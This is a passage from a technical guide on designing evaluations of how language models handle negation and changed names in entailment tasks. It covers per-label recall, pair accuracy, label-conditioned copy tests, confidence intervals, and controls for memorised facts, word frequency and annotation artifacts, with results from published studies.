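The test has 1,261 items, taken from Wikipedia sentences and a claim-checking dataset. People wrote the true and local negations because language models often produced a local negation when asked for a true one.

To score the answers, So and colleagues either appended each option to the prompt and took the one the model gave the highest probability, or shuffled the options and had the model name a letter. Llama 3.1 8B, the model they analysed most closely, got 46–54% of items wrong without examples, depending on the scoring and the instructions. Between 71% and 74% of its wrong choices were local negations. Sentences joined by "and" or "or" were the hardest, and in one setting the model chose the local negation for 58.5% of them. A model that only looks for "not" would make this mistake,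 but so would one that understands "not" and gets the logic of "and" wrong.

The scoring method affected both the number and the kind of errors. Paraphrases made up about 2% of the wrong choices when the tester compared probabilities, and 11–14% when the model named a letter. After So and colleagues trained the model on 3,772 sentences with their negations, the error rate fell to 21% with probabilities but only to 27% with letters, using the better instructions for each method. Larger models did better, especially with letters. In a small test, people did well on average, but some found the distinction hard.

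### One sentence at a time or two

It is easier for a model to pick the true sentence from a pair than to judge each sentence alone. *On the difficulty of producing good linguistic lies* (Catalán Gris and Gerdes, 2026), a workshop paper, measured the difference on 235 true statements from scientific articles about syntax, each paired with a false counterpart. The model, GPT-5.2, was given no premise, so the test measured knowledge rather than entailment, but the finding about format is relevant to both.

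When GPT-5.2 judged the statements one at a time, it rejected 92% of the false ones but also about 48% of the true ones, for an accuracy of 72.1%. When it saw each true statement next to its false counterpart, it preferred the true one 80.9% of the time when the true one came first and 78.3% when it came second. Replacing the false statements with plain negations of the true ones, made by adding "not" or "don't", didn't improve accuracy, which was 70.2% one at a time and 73–77% in pairs.

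Part of the gain comes from the format. A model biased toward answering "false" loses many points when it judges true statements alone. In a pair, it only has to find the true statement slightly more credible than the false one, so this bias no longer lowers its score. Catalán Gris and Gerdes warn that the two kinds of score can't be compared directly for this reason. Pairs also introduce a position bias. When both statements were true and unrelated, the model chose the second 61% of the time.

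When GPT-5.2 judged independent statements in lists of ten, it accepted 68.5% of the true ones, up from 52%, even though it was instructed to treat each statement separately.

The two halves of a minimal pair should go to the model in separate conversations. A prompt that shows "Ana was born in Lisbon" beside "Ana was not born in Lisbon" points the model to "not", when the test is meant to find out whether the model notices that word unaided. To find out how much the rest of the wording matters, a tester can use the design of *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025), which keeps the sentences, labels and output format fixed and changes a single instruction. One version asks neutrally for the relation, and the others tell the model to focus on support for the hypothesis, on conflict with it, or on what the premise leaves open. If the label for "Marta was born in Lisbon" changes with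 the instruction, the test result reflects the prompt as much as the model.

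## Score each label separately, then supply the label

People usually sum up a labelling test in one accuracy figure, the share of all items that the model labels correctly. HANS, a test set that McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen published in 2019, is a good example of how much that figure can hide. It targets models that answer "entailment" whenever the premise contains the words of the hypothesis. Every hypothesis in it uses only words from its premise, and in half of the pairs the hypothesis really does follow. In the other half it doesn't, for one of three reasons. With Ana, they look like this:

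- The words are the same but in another order, as in "Ana called Marta" and "Marta called Ana".
- The hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise, as in "The sister of Ana was born in Lisbon" and "Ana was born in Lisbon".
- The hypothesis is a complete clause of the premise, as in "If Ana was born in Lisbon, she speaks Portuguese" and "Ana was born in Lisbon".

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, trained BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI three times each and averaged their accuracy on HANS.

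| HANS pairs | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis follows | above 97% | above 97% |
| Doesn't follow, shared words | 9.53% | 80.51% |
| Doesn't follow, unbroken stretch | 1.44% | 30.23% |
| Doesn't follow, complete clause | 5.33% | 40.67% |
| All pairs | 52.41% | 74.48% |

BERT scored 52.41% overall because it answered "entailment" almost every time. It got nearly all of the pairs where the hypothesis follows right, but only about 5% of the rest, whereas guessing would get about half of each group right. RoBERTa still answered "entailment" for about 70% of the hypotheses that were an unbroken stretch of their premise, despite its seemingly decent overall score.

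Two models can also reach nearly the same total in different ways. Ravuru and Srivastava tried several repairs on BERT. Retraining it on data balanced for shortcuts such as shared words gave 56.84%, and erasing the parts of its internal representations that carry those shortcuts gave 57.34%. The retrained model stayed above 97% accuracy on entailed pairs but correctly labeled only 27% of the non-entailed pairs with shared words. The erased model correctly labeled 50% of those, but its accuracy on entailed pairs fell to about 72% because it rejected more hypotheses whether or not they were entailed. It also lost about 15 points on ordinary MNLI pairs.

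BERT probably learned the habit from MNLI. Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, found 2,380 training pairs whose premise contains every word of the hypothesis. Of these, 2,139 were entailments, so answering "entailment" to such a pair is right 90% of the time. Only 241 of the 391,722 training pairs are counterexamples to the habit. When Zhang and Pavlick trained Llama 2 on generated pairs chosen so that the habit always gave the right answer, its accuracy on the non-entailed HANS pairs with shared words dropped toward zero.

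### Recall for each true label

The remedy is to calculate accuracy separately for each true label, which gives the *recall* for that label:

recall(*L*) = (items with true label *L* that the model labels *L*) / (items with true label *L*).

A model that always predicts the same label has 100% recall for that label and 0% for the others. HANS has only two labels, so Zhang and Pavlick had to count both "neutral" and "contradiction" as "not entailed". A test of changed names needs recall for each of the three labels.

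Recall can also be split by whether the pair contains a negation. Ravuru and Srivastava did this for MNLI, which gave two groups for each label. Both models did worst on neutral pairs with a negation. BERT got 62% of these right, compared with about 84% of all pairs. The group has only 87 pairs, under 1% of the set, so it hardly affects overall accuracy. A likely cause of the low score is that "never" and similar words occur more often in contradictions. In MNLI, the odds that a pair is a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when "never" is present.

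A model that answers "contradiction" to everything has perfect recall for contradiction, so a tester should also check *precision*, the share of the model's "contradiction" answers that are correct. The tester should also print the full table of true labels against the model's labels.

### Three wrong rules on four cells

HANS can't test an added "not" or a new name directly, because every word of its hypotheses already occurs in the premise. The basic design for negation has four cells, which pair an affirmative or negated premise with an affirmative or negated hypothesis. The table shows the true labels (E for entailment, C for contradiction) and the answers of three imaginary models that each follow a simple wrong rule.

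| Premise | Hypothesis | True label | Ignores "not" | "Not" in the hypothesis means C | Any "not" means C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana was born in Lisbon | Ana was born in Lisbon | E | E | E | E |
| Ana was born in Lisbon | Ana was not born in Lisbon | C | E | C | C |
| Ana was not born in Lisbon | Ana was born in Lisbon | C | E | E | C |
| Ana was not born in Lisbon | Ana was not born in Lisbon | E | E | C | C |
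| Accuracy | | | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Recall, entailment | | | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Recall, contradiction | | | 0% | 50% | 100% |

The first two models both score 50%, but they need different fixes because one ignores "not" completely and the other responds to it only in the hypothesis. The third scores 75% without comparing the sentences at all. It passes any test that omits the last cell, and many tests omit it because a pair with "not" in both sentences seems redundant.

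*Pair accuracy*, the share of minimal pairs in which the model gets both items right, is stricter than either measure. If the tester pairs the cells that differ by a "not" in the hypothesis, the model that ignores "not" gets exactly one item right in each pair and scores 0%, while the other two score 50%. If the tester pairs the cells that differ by a "not" in the premise, the second model drops to 0% and the third stays at 50%. Both figures are worth reporting.

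The strictest measure is the share of squares in which the model gets all four cells right. All three wrong rules score 0% on it. A model that picks one of three labels at random gets, on average, a third of the items right, a ninth of the pairs and one square in 81.

Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, reported both item and square accuracy on real sentences. They recovered 155 squares whose labels run E, C, C, E, as in the table, from the negated MNLI pairs of Hossain and colleagues. Qwen3-8B labelled 80.2% of the items correctly but only 54.8% of the squares. The smaller Phi-4 Mini got 54.8% of the items and 18.1% of the squares. If errors were scattered at random, about 41% of Qwen's squares and 9% of Phi's would have been fully correct (0.802 and 0.548, each to the fourth power), so both models' errors clustered in particular squares. Some sentences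 may be hard for reasons other than the "not", so a tester should read the failed squares before blaming negation.

Each form of negation should also have its own row. On invented sentences, Phi-4 Mini's accuracy was 92.3% with "did not" and 85.2% with "didn't". Qwen3-8B scored 99.8% with each of the six forms that Doan and colleagues tried, including "failed to", which contains no negative word.

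### Add the changed names

None of the four cells requires a neutral answer, so a model could get them all right and still treat Ana and Marta as the same person. Changing "Ana" to "Marta" in the hypothesis adds four cells, all neutral.

Suppose a test has 50 items in each of the eight cells, and the model treats any "not" as a contradiction and ignores names. The table below shows all the answers it would give.

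| True label | Answers "entailment" | Answers "neutral" | Answers "contradiction" | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment (100 items) | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50% |
| Neutral (200 items) | 50 | 0 | 150 | 0% |
| Contradiction (100 items) | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100% |

Overall accuracy is 37.5%, half the accuracy on the first four cells. The most useful part of the table is the empty middle column, which shows that the model never answers "neutral". Recall for contradiction is perfect, but precision is 33%, since only 100 of the model's 300 "contradiction" answers are right. With chat models, the tester should add a column for replies that a script couldn't read.

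Doan and colleagues ran this kind of test on seven open models. They generated 1,000 simple events, such as "Jack visited PlaceA", and tested each in the four cells. They then made 16,000 more items by changing the person, the object or more of the sentence, so that the right answer became "cannot be determined". The models had to choose between T, F and U.

| Model | Four cells | Changed content |
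|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100.0% | 98.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.7% | 94.8% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 95.9% | 51.7% |
| Phi-4 Mini | 93.3% | 98.9% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 90.1% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.9% | 0.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 50.1% | 0.1% |

Granite looks better than Phi-4 Mini on the four cells alone, but it gives a definite verdict on nearly half of the items where the premise is about something else. Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 chose T for almost every item, which explains their 50% and their near-zero scores on changed content. Since T was always the first option and always stood for "must be true", their scores could come from a preference for that letter. Shuffling the letters would have shown whether they did. The right-hand column also averages several kinds of change, including sentences with nothing in common, so it doesn't measure only whether a model notices a new name.

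Stability scores can be misleading. In another experiment in the same study, Doan and colleagues gave each model three premises, only one of them relevant, and added or removed "not" in an irrelevant one, which should not change the answer. Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 kept the same answer more often than Qwen3-8B (100% of cases versus 98.9%) because a model that always answers T never changes its answer.

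Changing the subject doesn't always make the label neutral. "No one was born in Lisbon" contradicts "Ana was born in Lisbon", although the subjects differ. Doan and colleagues propose that models first check whether the two sentences describe the same event, and they acknowledge that this account gives the wrong label for such pairs. The changed-name items should therefore use only proper names.

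### State the label and hide the word

A tester can also reverse the test by stating the relation and asking the model for a missing word. The tester gives the premise "Ana was born in Lisbon", tells the model that the next sentence follows from it or contradicts it, and then gives either "Ana was born in ____" or "Ana was not born in ____". The relation has to come before the blank so that left-to-right models can use it.

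Stating the relation settles what the model is supposed to write, which the unlabelled blank of the Self-Contained Negation Test leaves open. Each of the four prompts now has a definite answer:

- "Ana was born in ____" follows from the premise only with "Lisbon".
- "Ana was born in ____" contradicts the premise with any other city.
- "Ana was not born in ____" follows with any other city.
- "Ana was not born in ____" contradicts the premise only with "Lisbon".

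The next table gives the copy rates, from 0 to 1, for four idealised models. These rates are also illustrations derived from the definitions, and a real model would fall somewhere between them.

| Model | "Born in", follows | "Born in", contradicts | "Not born in", follows | "Not born in", contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses both the label and "not" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Only copies | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
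| Ignores "not" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ignores the label | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A test that hides the last word of ordinary labelled pairs uses just the outer two columns, but only the inner two reveal a model that copies.

The average copy rate is no help here. It is 0.5 for the model that uses everything and also for the two that ignore something. Counting right answers doesn't separate the three faulty models either, since each gets two of the four prompts right. Three differences do the job. If *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are the copy rates in the order of the columns, then

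- label effect = (*a* − *b* + *c* − *d*)/2,
- negation effect = (*a* + *b* − *c* − *d*)/2,
- joint effect = (*a* − *b* − *c* + *d*)/2.

The model that ignores "not" has a label effect of 1, the model that ignores the label has a negation effect of 1, and the model that combines the two has a joint effect of 1. Their other effects are zero, and the pure copier's effects are all zero. A model with rates of 0.95, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.90 has a label effect of −0.025, a negation effect of 0.075 and a joint effect of 0.375. It mostly copies, but it tends to depart from copying in the right places.

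The tester can also calculate these differences from the log probability of "Lisbon", as in the blank-filling test, but should still report the copy rates. For example, the Llama 3.1 model that Zhou and colleagues tested reacted to "not" in 98.8% of cases but answered only 54.6% of the negated prompts correctly.

A model could reach the ideal pattern without understanding either sentence. If it counts "not" and "contradicts" as negative words, copies the premise's city when the count is even, and writes another city when it is odd, its rates are also 1, 0, 0 and 1. An irrelevant negation in the premise, as in "Ana, who does not drive, was born in Lisbon", would reveal this because the model would then get all four prompts wrong.

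For changed names, the tester hides the name and contrasts the labels "follows from" and "neither follows from nor contradicts". A left-to-right model needs the name at the end, so the hypothesis becomes "Lisbon is the birthplace of ____". The right answer is "Ana" for "follows from" and any other person's name for "neither". A model that copies the name from the premise would write "Ana" for both labels, but so would a model that ignores the label and writes something true. Adding "Lisbon is not the birthplace of ____" separates them. For this sentence, "Ana" is right for "contradicts" and wrong for "neither". The copier would still write "Ana" for both labels, while the model that writes something true would avoid "Ana" for both.

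### Published versions of the parts

Nobody seems to have published a test that crosses the two relations with the two hypotheses and counts copies. Several studies have built the components of such a test, mostly to train classifiers or make training data.

Ding, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Discriminatively-Tuned Generative Classifiers for Robust Natural Language Inference*, built a classifier that predicts the hypothesis from the premise and a label. To label a pair, it scores the hypothesis under each label *y*,

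score(*y*) = log P(*y*) + Σ log P(word *t* | earlier words, premise, *y*),

and picks the label with the highest score. Ding and colleagues treated all labels as equally likely beforehand, so the first term drops out. They trained the model to predict hypotheses, and then trained it further to give the right label a higher score than the wrong ones. The table compares its accuracy on SNLI with that of two ordinary classifiers, by the number of training examples per label.

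| Examples per label | Ding and colleagues | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 43.5% | 33.4% | 35.1% |
| 100 | 50.6% | 47.4% | 49.3% |
| 500 | 60.6% | 70.1% | 75.9% |
| All | 82.2% | 90.6% | 91.7% |

The classifier has an advantage only when data are scarce, but its 82.2% accuracy is far above a third, which is what matters for a label-conditioned test. If the supplied label had no effect on the predicted words, all three labels would get the same score and the classifier could only guess.

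That doesn't prove the label affects the right word. The difference between two labels' scores is a sum with one term per word,

score(C) − score(E) = Σ log [P(word *t* | …, C) / P(word *t* | …, E)],

and a single word can decide it. Suppose a model gives "not" a probability of 0.5 under contradiction and 0.1 under entailment, and gives each city the same probability under both labels. It then labels "Ana was not born in Lisbon" a contradiction, which is right, purely because of the "not". It also labels "Ana was not born in Porto" a contradiction, which is wrong. Hiding only the city isolates the one term of the sum that shows whether the model connects the label to the city.

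Copying helped the classifier of Ding and colleagues. At each position it calculates a probability of copying a word from the premise,

p = σ(**w** · [**h**, **s**, **v**] + *b*),

where **h** represents the hypothesis so far, **s** summarises the relevant part of the premise and **v** represents the label. The function σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, and the model learns **w** and *b*. Without this mechanism, accuracy fell from 82.2% to 74.4% on SNLI and from 62.6% to 54.7% on RTE. So copying is a fault only when the label doesn't control it, and in this formula the label is one of the inputs.

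Ding and colleagues also had the model write hypotheses. Given "There is no child holding a water gun or getting sprayed with water" and the label contradiction, it wrote "A child is holding a water gun." For the label neutral, it changed a man sitting near a bike to a man "sitting in a bike". Ding and colleagues judged that the hypotheses generally fit their labels and that the entailments were better than the contradictions. In both contradictions they print, the premise starts with "There is no" and the model drops the "no", so these examples don't show whether it could add a negation or change a name.

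*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) argues that this approach should resist shortcuts because a model that has to predict the whole input can't rely on one convenient feature. It reports clear advantages when the test data differ from the training data. The argument is weaker for entailment pairs, though, because a model can predict most of a hypothesis by copying the premise.

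Tam, Menon and colleagues (2021), in *Improving and Simplifying Pattern Exploiting Training*, came closest to hiding a word under a stated label, but they used it as a training method. They put "Yes" or "No" between the premise and the hypothesis, hid random words, and trained the model to restore a hidden word when the label was right and not to restore it when the label was wrong. For a hidden word *w*, the text *x* around it, the right label *y*\* and wrong labels *y*, the quantity to minimise is

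−log P(*w* | *x*, *y*\*) − Σ log(1 − P(*w* | *x*, *y*)).

If the hidden word is "Lisbon" in "Ana was born in Lisbon", supplying the label "Yes" raises its probability and supplying "No" lowers it. The first two columns of the copy-rate table cover these two cases.

With 32 labelled examples, this method raised accuracy on RTE from 64.3% to 75.1%. Training with only correct labels still gave 72.2%, so about three quarters of the gain came from restoring hidden words under a correct label, which a model can often do by copying. The method assumes that a hidden word makes sense only with the right label, but Tam and colleagues choose the words at random, which they call naive. If the hidden word is "was", the label doesn't affect it, so a test should hide only the word that the label determines.

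*FlipDA* (2021) used the same idea to create training examples. Its program hides parts of both sentences, states a label as "Yes", "No" or "Maybe", sometimes deliberately a different one from the original, and has the model T5 fill the gaps. Sadat and Caragea (2022), in *Learning to Infer from Unlabeled Data*, wrote the label out in full, with one template for each relation:

- premise "implies" hypothesis,
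- premise "contradicts" hypothesis,
- premise "neither implies nor contradicts" hypothesis.

They hid half of the words that the two sentences share and had a masked model fill them in. They hid each word in both places, so the model had nothing to copy, which suited their goal of varying the sentences without changing the labels. A copy test instead needs the word visible in the premise and hidden in the hypothesis. The templates carry over unchanged, except that the label moves to the front for left-to-right models.

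Sadat and Caragea trained one copy of BART, a text-generating model, to write hypotheses for all three relations, with the label added at the end of the premise. In many cases it also wrote the same hypothesis whatever the label. Training a separate BART for each relation produced hypotheses that fitted their labels better. This is good evidence that the bottom row of the copy-rate table shows a real failure, even in a model trained with the labels. The label's position may have contributed, since a single word after a long premise can easily have little effect on the output. Zhang and Pavlick trained a Llama 2 model to write pairs, putting the label first, in a sentence stating the relationship. With enough pairs, training on them improved weak classifiers about as much as real MNLI data did, so the stated labels must have been right fairly often.

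### Check the label words, the fills and the sample size

A model that doesn't know what "contradicts" means has the same copy rates as one that ignores the word. Some models struggle to use label words as instructed. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) changed which word stood for "correct" and scored the models' verdicts on a scale where guessing gives about 0.5.

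| Word that means "correct" | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0.479 | 0.579 | 0.802 |
| False | 0.469 | 0.453 | 0.753 |
| 0 | 0.754 | 0.711 | 0.838 |

All three models did best with the digit, which has less negative meaning to overcome. "Contradicts" is used in its ordinary sense, so the problem should be smaller, but this needs checking. One check is to give the model complete pairs without any "not", such as Lisbon in the premise and Porto in the hypothesis, and ask which relation holds. Another is to repeat the test with other wordings, such as "is incompatible with". A third is to run the prompts with no relation stated. If the copy rates are the same with and without the label, the label has no effect, though this comparison doesn't show why.

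The possible fills have to exclude one another. "Ana has visited Porto" doesn't contradict "Ana has visited Lisbon", so a relation like "has visited" leaves no right answer in the second column. Even with "born in", a model could write "Portugal" or "Alfama", which don't contradict the premise. The simplest solution is to use a fixed list, for example ten cities, and take the city the model gives the highest probability as its choice. A model that picked at random would then copy the premise's city 10% of the time, so the baseline is 10%, not zero.

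When the model can write anything, an answer that avoids copying can still fail. Yoon and colleagues separately scored whether an answer to a negated question was the right kind of thing, regardless of whether it was true. Doing the same here divides the answers into copies, other cities, and everything else, with shares that add up to 100%.

Accuracy on small groups of pairs is unstable. BERT's accuracy of 9.53% on the non-entailed HANS pairs with shared words had a standard deviation of 9.78 points across three training runs, while its overall accuracy varied by only 1.65 points. On the 87 neutral MNLI pairs with a negation, one pair changes accuracy by more than a point. Three repairs of RoBERTa had the same average accuracy there, 77.01%, because each got an average of 67 pairs right.

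The usual margin of error, 1.96 standard errors on each side, breaks down near 0 and 1, where a good model's copy rates should be. If a model never copies in 50 items, the formula gives a margin of zero. The Wilson interval avoids this. For a rate *p* measured on *n* items, with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it runs between

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

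The 95% confidence interval is 0 to about 7% for no copies in 50 items, and 67% to 85% for 67 right out of 87. Differences of a few points between repairs on the second group therefore mean little.

The joint effect combines four rates, and with *n* items per column its standard error is at most 1/(2√*n*) if the columns are independent. That gives a margin of about 0.10 on each side with 100 items and 0.05 with 400. But the four prompts about one person are related, so it's better to resample whole sets of four with replacement about a thousand times, recalculating the effect each time, and take the range that covers the middle 95% of the results.

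Neither method helps if all the items come from one sentence with the names changed. Such a set gives a precise result for only one wording, and copy rates can depend heavily on wording. The tester should write at least a few dozen different sentences and draw those at random too, including every item made from each sentence drawn.

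## Rule out memory, word frequency and the word "not"

A model that labels an edited pair "entailment" may have missed the edit, but it may also have given that answer for another reason. Suppose Ana is a well-known writer from Lisbon, the premise is "Ana was born in Porto" and the hypothesis is "Ana was born in Lisbon". A model could notice both cities and still answer "entailment" because its training text often said she was from Lisbon.

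*DERELAB* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether models give up a conclusion when new evidence counts against it, found something similar. Several models correctly labelled the new evidence as weakening the conclusion but, in the same turn, still answered that the conclusion followed. Nearly all the models tested showed this bias towards the earlier conclusion, though extended reasoning suppressed it in Qwen3-32B.

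A tester can check for this by asking about the edit directly ("Do the two sentences name the same city?"). The question should go in a separate conversation, because in *DERELAB* the order of the two questions affected the answers. A right answer shows only that the model can find the difference when told to look for it. Each control below tests one rival explanation by adding items on which that explanation and a missed edit predict different answers.

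### Memory: change the premise and keep the hypothesis

McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, tested how much models' entailment labels depend on stored facts. The models were LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) and PaLM-540B. The main test set was 1,784 pairs from the Levy/Holt dataset, in which both sentences mention the same two people, places or things but connect them with different phrases. The entailment holds in only one direction. For example, "Google bought YouTube" entails "Google owns YouTube", but the reverse is neutral because a company can come to own another in other ways.

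To find out which hypotheses each model already accepted, they first showed it each hypothesis alone and asked whether it was true, false or unknown. They then replaced the connecting phrase in each premise with a random one that fitted the same kinds of names. "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" entails "George Bush is a politician from Texas", but the replacement, "George Bush resided in Texas", does not. In this *random-premise test*, any "entailment" answer is an error. For Ana, the tester could keep the hypothesis "Ana was born in Lisbon" and change the premise to "Ana has visited Lisbon".

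The models were more likely to make this error when they already accepted the hypothesis, by a factor of 1.9 for LLaMA, 2.2 for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for PaLM. GPT-3.5 answered "entailment" to 41.3% of the random premises when it accepted the hypothesis and to 18.8% when it didn't. Telling it to ignore whether the statements were true lowered these rates only slightly, to 39.0% and 17.6%. LLaMA and PaLM were trained only to predict text, so McKenna and colleagues attribute the bias to that training.

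Some of the answers counted as errors were correct. In a manual check, 9.6% of the new pairs turned out to be real entailments and 3.8% were unclear. Those pairs could explain much of the gap only if most of them had hypotheses that the model already accepted, which seems unlikely. Still, anyone who builds a random-premise test should read the pairs and remove the accidental entailments.

### Replace the names

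The same study also kept the connecting phrases and replaced the names, which leaves the true labels unchanged. For example, "India exports tons of rice" entails "India exports rice", and the entailment still holds when India and rice are replaced with "location X" and "food Y", or with Helsinki and Granny Smith apples. The replacement names came from the rarest 5% or the most common 5% in a large collection of news. The table gives recall for entailment.

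| Model | Original names | Placeholders | Rare names | Common names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 68.4% | 66.9% | 63.8% | 53.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 92.3% | 75.7% | 66.5% | 55.3% |
| PaLM-540B | 76.2% | 50.8% | 58.7% | 52.4% |

McKenna and colleagues conclude that models use names to look up stored statements. Common names lowered the performance of LLaMA and GPT-3.5 the most, and the researchers suggest that the more a model has read about someone, the worse it is at drawing new inferences about that person.

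GPT-3.5's drop in recall from 92.3% to 55.3% mostly reflects a weaker tendency to answer "entailment", not a loss of ability. Its precision rose from 62.4% to 68.8%. Half the pairs are entailments, so these figures imply that it wrongly accepted about 56% of the non-entailments with the original names and about 25% with common ones. Its overall accuracy fell only from about 68% to 65%. The original names had encouraged it to answer "entailment" whether or not that was correct, which fits the memory explanation. This is also a reason to report recall for both labels after replacing names.

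### Split the items by what memory predicts

The study's last step was to divide the test pairs into those that can be labeled correctly from memory alone and those for which memory gives the wrong label. "Google bought YouTube" and "Google owns YouTube" belong to the first group, because the hypothesis is true and follows from the premise. The reversed pair belongs to the second, because the hypothesis is true but doesn't follow. In the scores below, guessing gets 0 and a perfect model gets 100.

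| Model | Memory gives the right label | Memory gives the wrong label | Right label, placeholders for names | Wrong label, placeholders for names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 65.5 | 8.1 | 52.1 | 34.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.0 | 10.8 | 67.1 | 18.8 |
| PaLM-540B | 79.1 | 31.5 | 58.1 | 46.6 |

GPT-3.5 classified well on the half of the data where memory gave the right label, and did little better than guessing on the other half. Placeholders narrowed the gap for all three models. On the older RTE-1 dataset, PaLM showed almost no gap (87.1 against 83.4), so its size depends on the sentences as well as the model. In a smaller check, GPT-4 also did better where memory gave the right label.

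Memory affects where a tester should put an edit. If the real Ana was born in Lisbon, a model can reject the hypothesis "Ana was born in Porto" from memory, so it can pass the test without looking at the premise. If the tester instead puts "Porto" in the premise and leaves "Lisbon" in the hypothesis, memory gives the wrong answer. A test about famous people needs some pairs with an edited premise and others with an edited hypothesis. A test about invented people avoids the problem.

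Newer models vary widely. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) gave 14 models syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. Some conclusions matched everyday beliefs about the world and others clashed with them. Here is the accuracy of five of the models.

| Model | Logic and belief agree | Logic and belief clash |
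|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.3% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0% | 98.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.2% | 98.4% |

The average gap across the 14 models was 10.8 points, but few models were close to that average. Size doesn't explain the differences, since GPT-OSS-20B is far smaller than the Llama model, and a model built to reason at length still lost 28 points. A tester therefore has to run the memory control on the model being tested. Formal arguments may also be easier to judge on logic alone than ordinary sentences, so a model with a gap of about one point here could have a larger gap on entailment pairs.

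### Word frequency: test both directions

McKenna and colleagues found another shortcut, which doesn't rely on stored facts. Models answered "entailment" more readily when the connecting phrase in the premise was rarer than the one in the hypothesis. This shortcut often gives the right answer because specific words tend to be rarer than general ones. For example, "sprint" is rarer than "run", and sprinting entails running.

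The models' training text wasn't available, so the researchers took frequencies from Google's collection of scanned books. They left out pairs where the two phrases were about equally common, which made up a third of the total. They also used random premises and replaced names with placeholders, so the models had almost no stored facts to use. The three models were then 1.6, 1.8 and 2.0 times as likely to answer "entailment" wrongly when the premise had the rarer phrase. On the original pairs, GPT-3.5 scored 53.5 where the frequency rule gave the right label and 43.2 where it didn't, a much smaller gap than the one for memory.

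Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025), in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, found that in four entailment datasets, verbs in the hypothesis were on average more common than verbs in the premise when the pair was an entailment, and rarer when it was not. The difference is large in Levy/Holt and very small in MNLI. They then tested four open models on Levy/Holt before and after training them on entailment pairs that are logically valid but factually false. A score of 100 is perfect.

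| Model | Rule right, before | Rule wrong, before | Rule right, after | Rule wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 74.0 | 61.7 | 85.2 | 62.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 8B | 73.5 | 65.0 | 80.8 | 62.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 65.3 | 57.2 | 83.6 | 58.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 84.3 | 70.6 | 85.3 | 69.7 |

Almost all the improvement came on pairs where the frequency rule already gave the right answer. On the others, scores rose or fell by less than three points. A tester who looked only at the average would conclude that training had taught the three smaller models to recognise entailment better.

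Cheng and colleagues also counted verbs in WordNet, a dictionary that links specific words to general ones. The general verbs were about three times as common as the specific ones (12.18 against 4.13 on their scale). This explains why the shortcut is useful and why training strengthens it. They tested no model with more than 70 billion parameters and warn that their conclusions may not apply to the largest models.

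In the Ana pairs, both sentences have the same verb, so verb frequency alone can't decide the label. But "was not born in" is rarer than "was born in", so a model that follows phrase frequency would lean towards "entailment" when the premise has the "not" and away from it when the hypothesis does. A model that overlooks "not" would answer "entailment" both ways. Running each pair in both directions distinguishes the two models. The frequency counts in both studies leave out names, so the tester should also swap the names, putting Lisbon in the premise and Porto in the hypothesis for half the items and the reverse for the rest.

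### When "not" gives the answer away

People asked to write a contradiction often just negate something. For an SNLI premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks who is talking to two men, a worker wrote the contradiction "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" are strong signs of contradiction in datasets written this way.

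To measure how well these habits predict the label, they trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Any accuracy this *hypothesis-only baseline* achieves above the share of the most common label must come from cues in the wording. It labeled 67.0% of SNLI correctly, while always choosing the most common label gets 34.3%. On the two MNLI test sets it got 53.9% and 52.3%, against about 35%. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) applied the idea to ten datasets, and on six of them the baseline did significantly better than always choosing the most common label.

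The method is still in use. The baseline in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) gives only the hypothesis *h* to ELECTRA, a pretrained network, and turns its output into three label probabilities:

*z* = ELECTRA(*h*), *p* = softmax(*Uz* + *c*),

where training sets the weights *U* and *c*, and softmax makes the three numbers positive and makes them add up to 1. The premise appears nowhere in the formula.

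According to *Analyzing machine-learned representations* (2019), 58.4% of the SNLI pairs with a negation are contradictions, compared with 33.3% by chance. But only 3.3% of contradictions contain a negation, so most of the 67% must come from other cues, such as the word "sleeping", which contradicts almost any activity in a photo.

A model can also learn to rely too much on "not", even when the cue is rare. The same study found that InferSent, an older entailment model, tended to call a pair a contradiction whenever only one sentence had a negation. Such a model gets "Ana was not born in Lisbon" right but fails when the premise is "Ana, who does not drive, was born in Lisbon" and the hypothesis is "Ana was born in Lisbon", which is an entailment. Neutral pairs such as "Marta was not born in Lisbon" also expose this error. Pairs with "not" in both sentences only catch models that follow the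 cruder rule that any "not" means contradiction.

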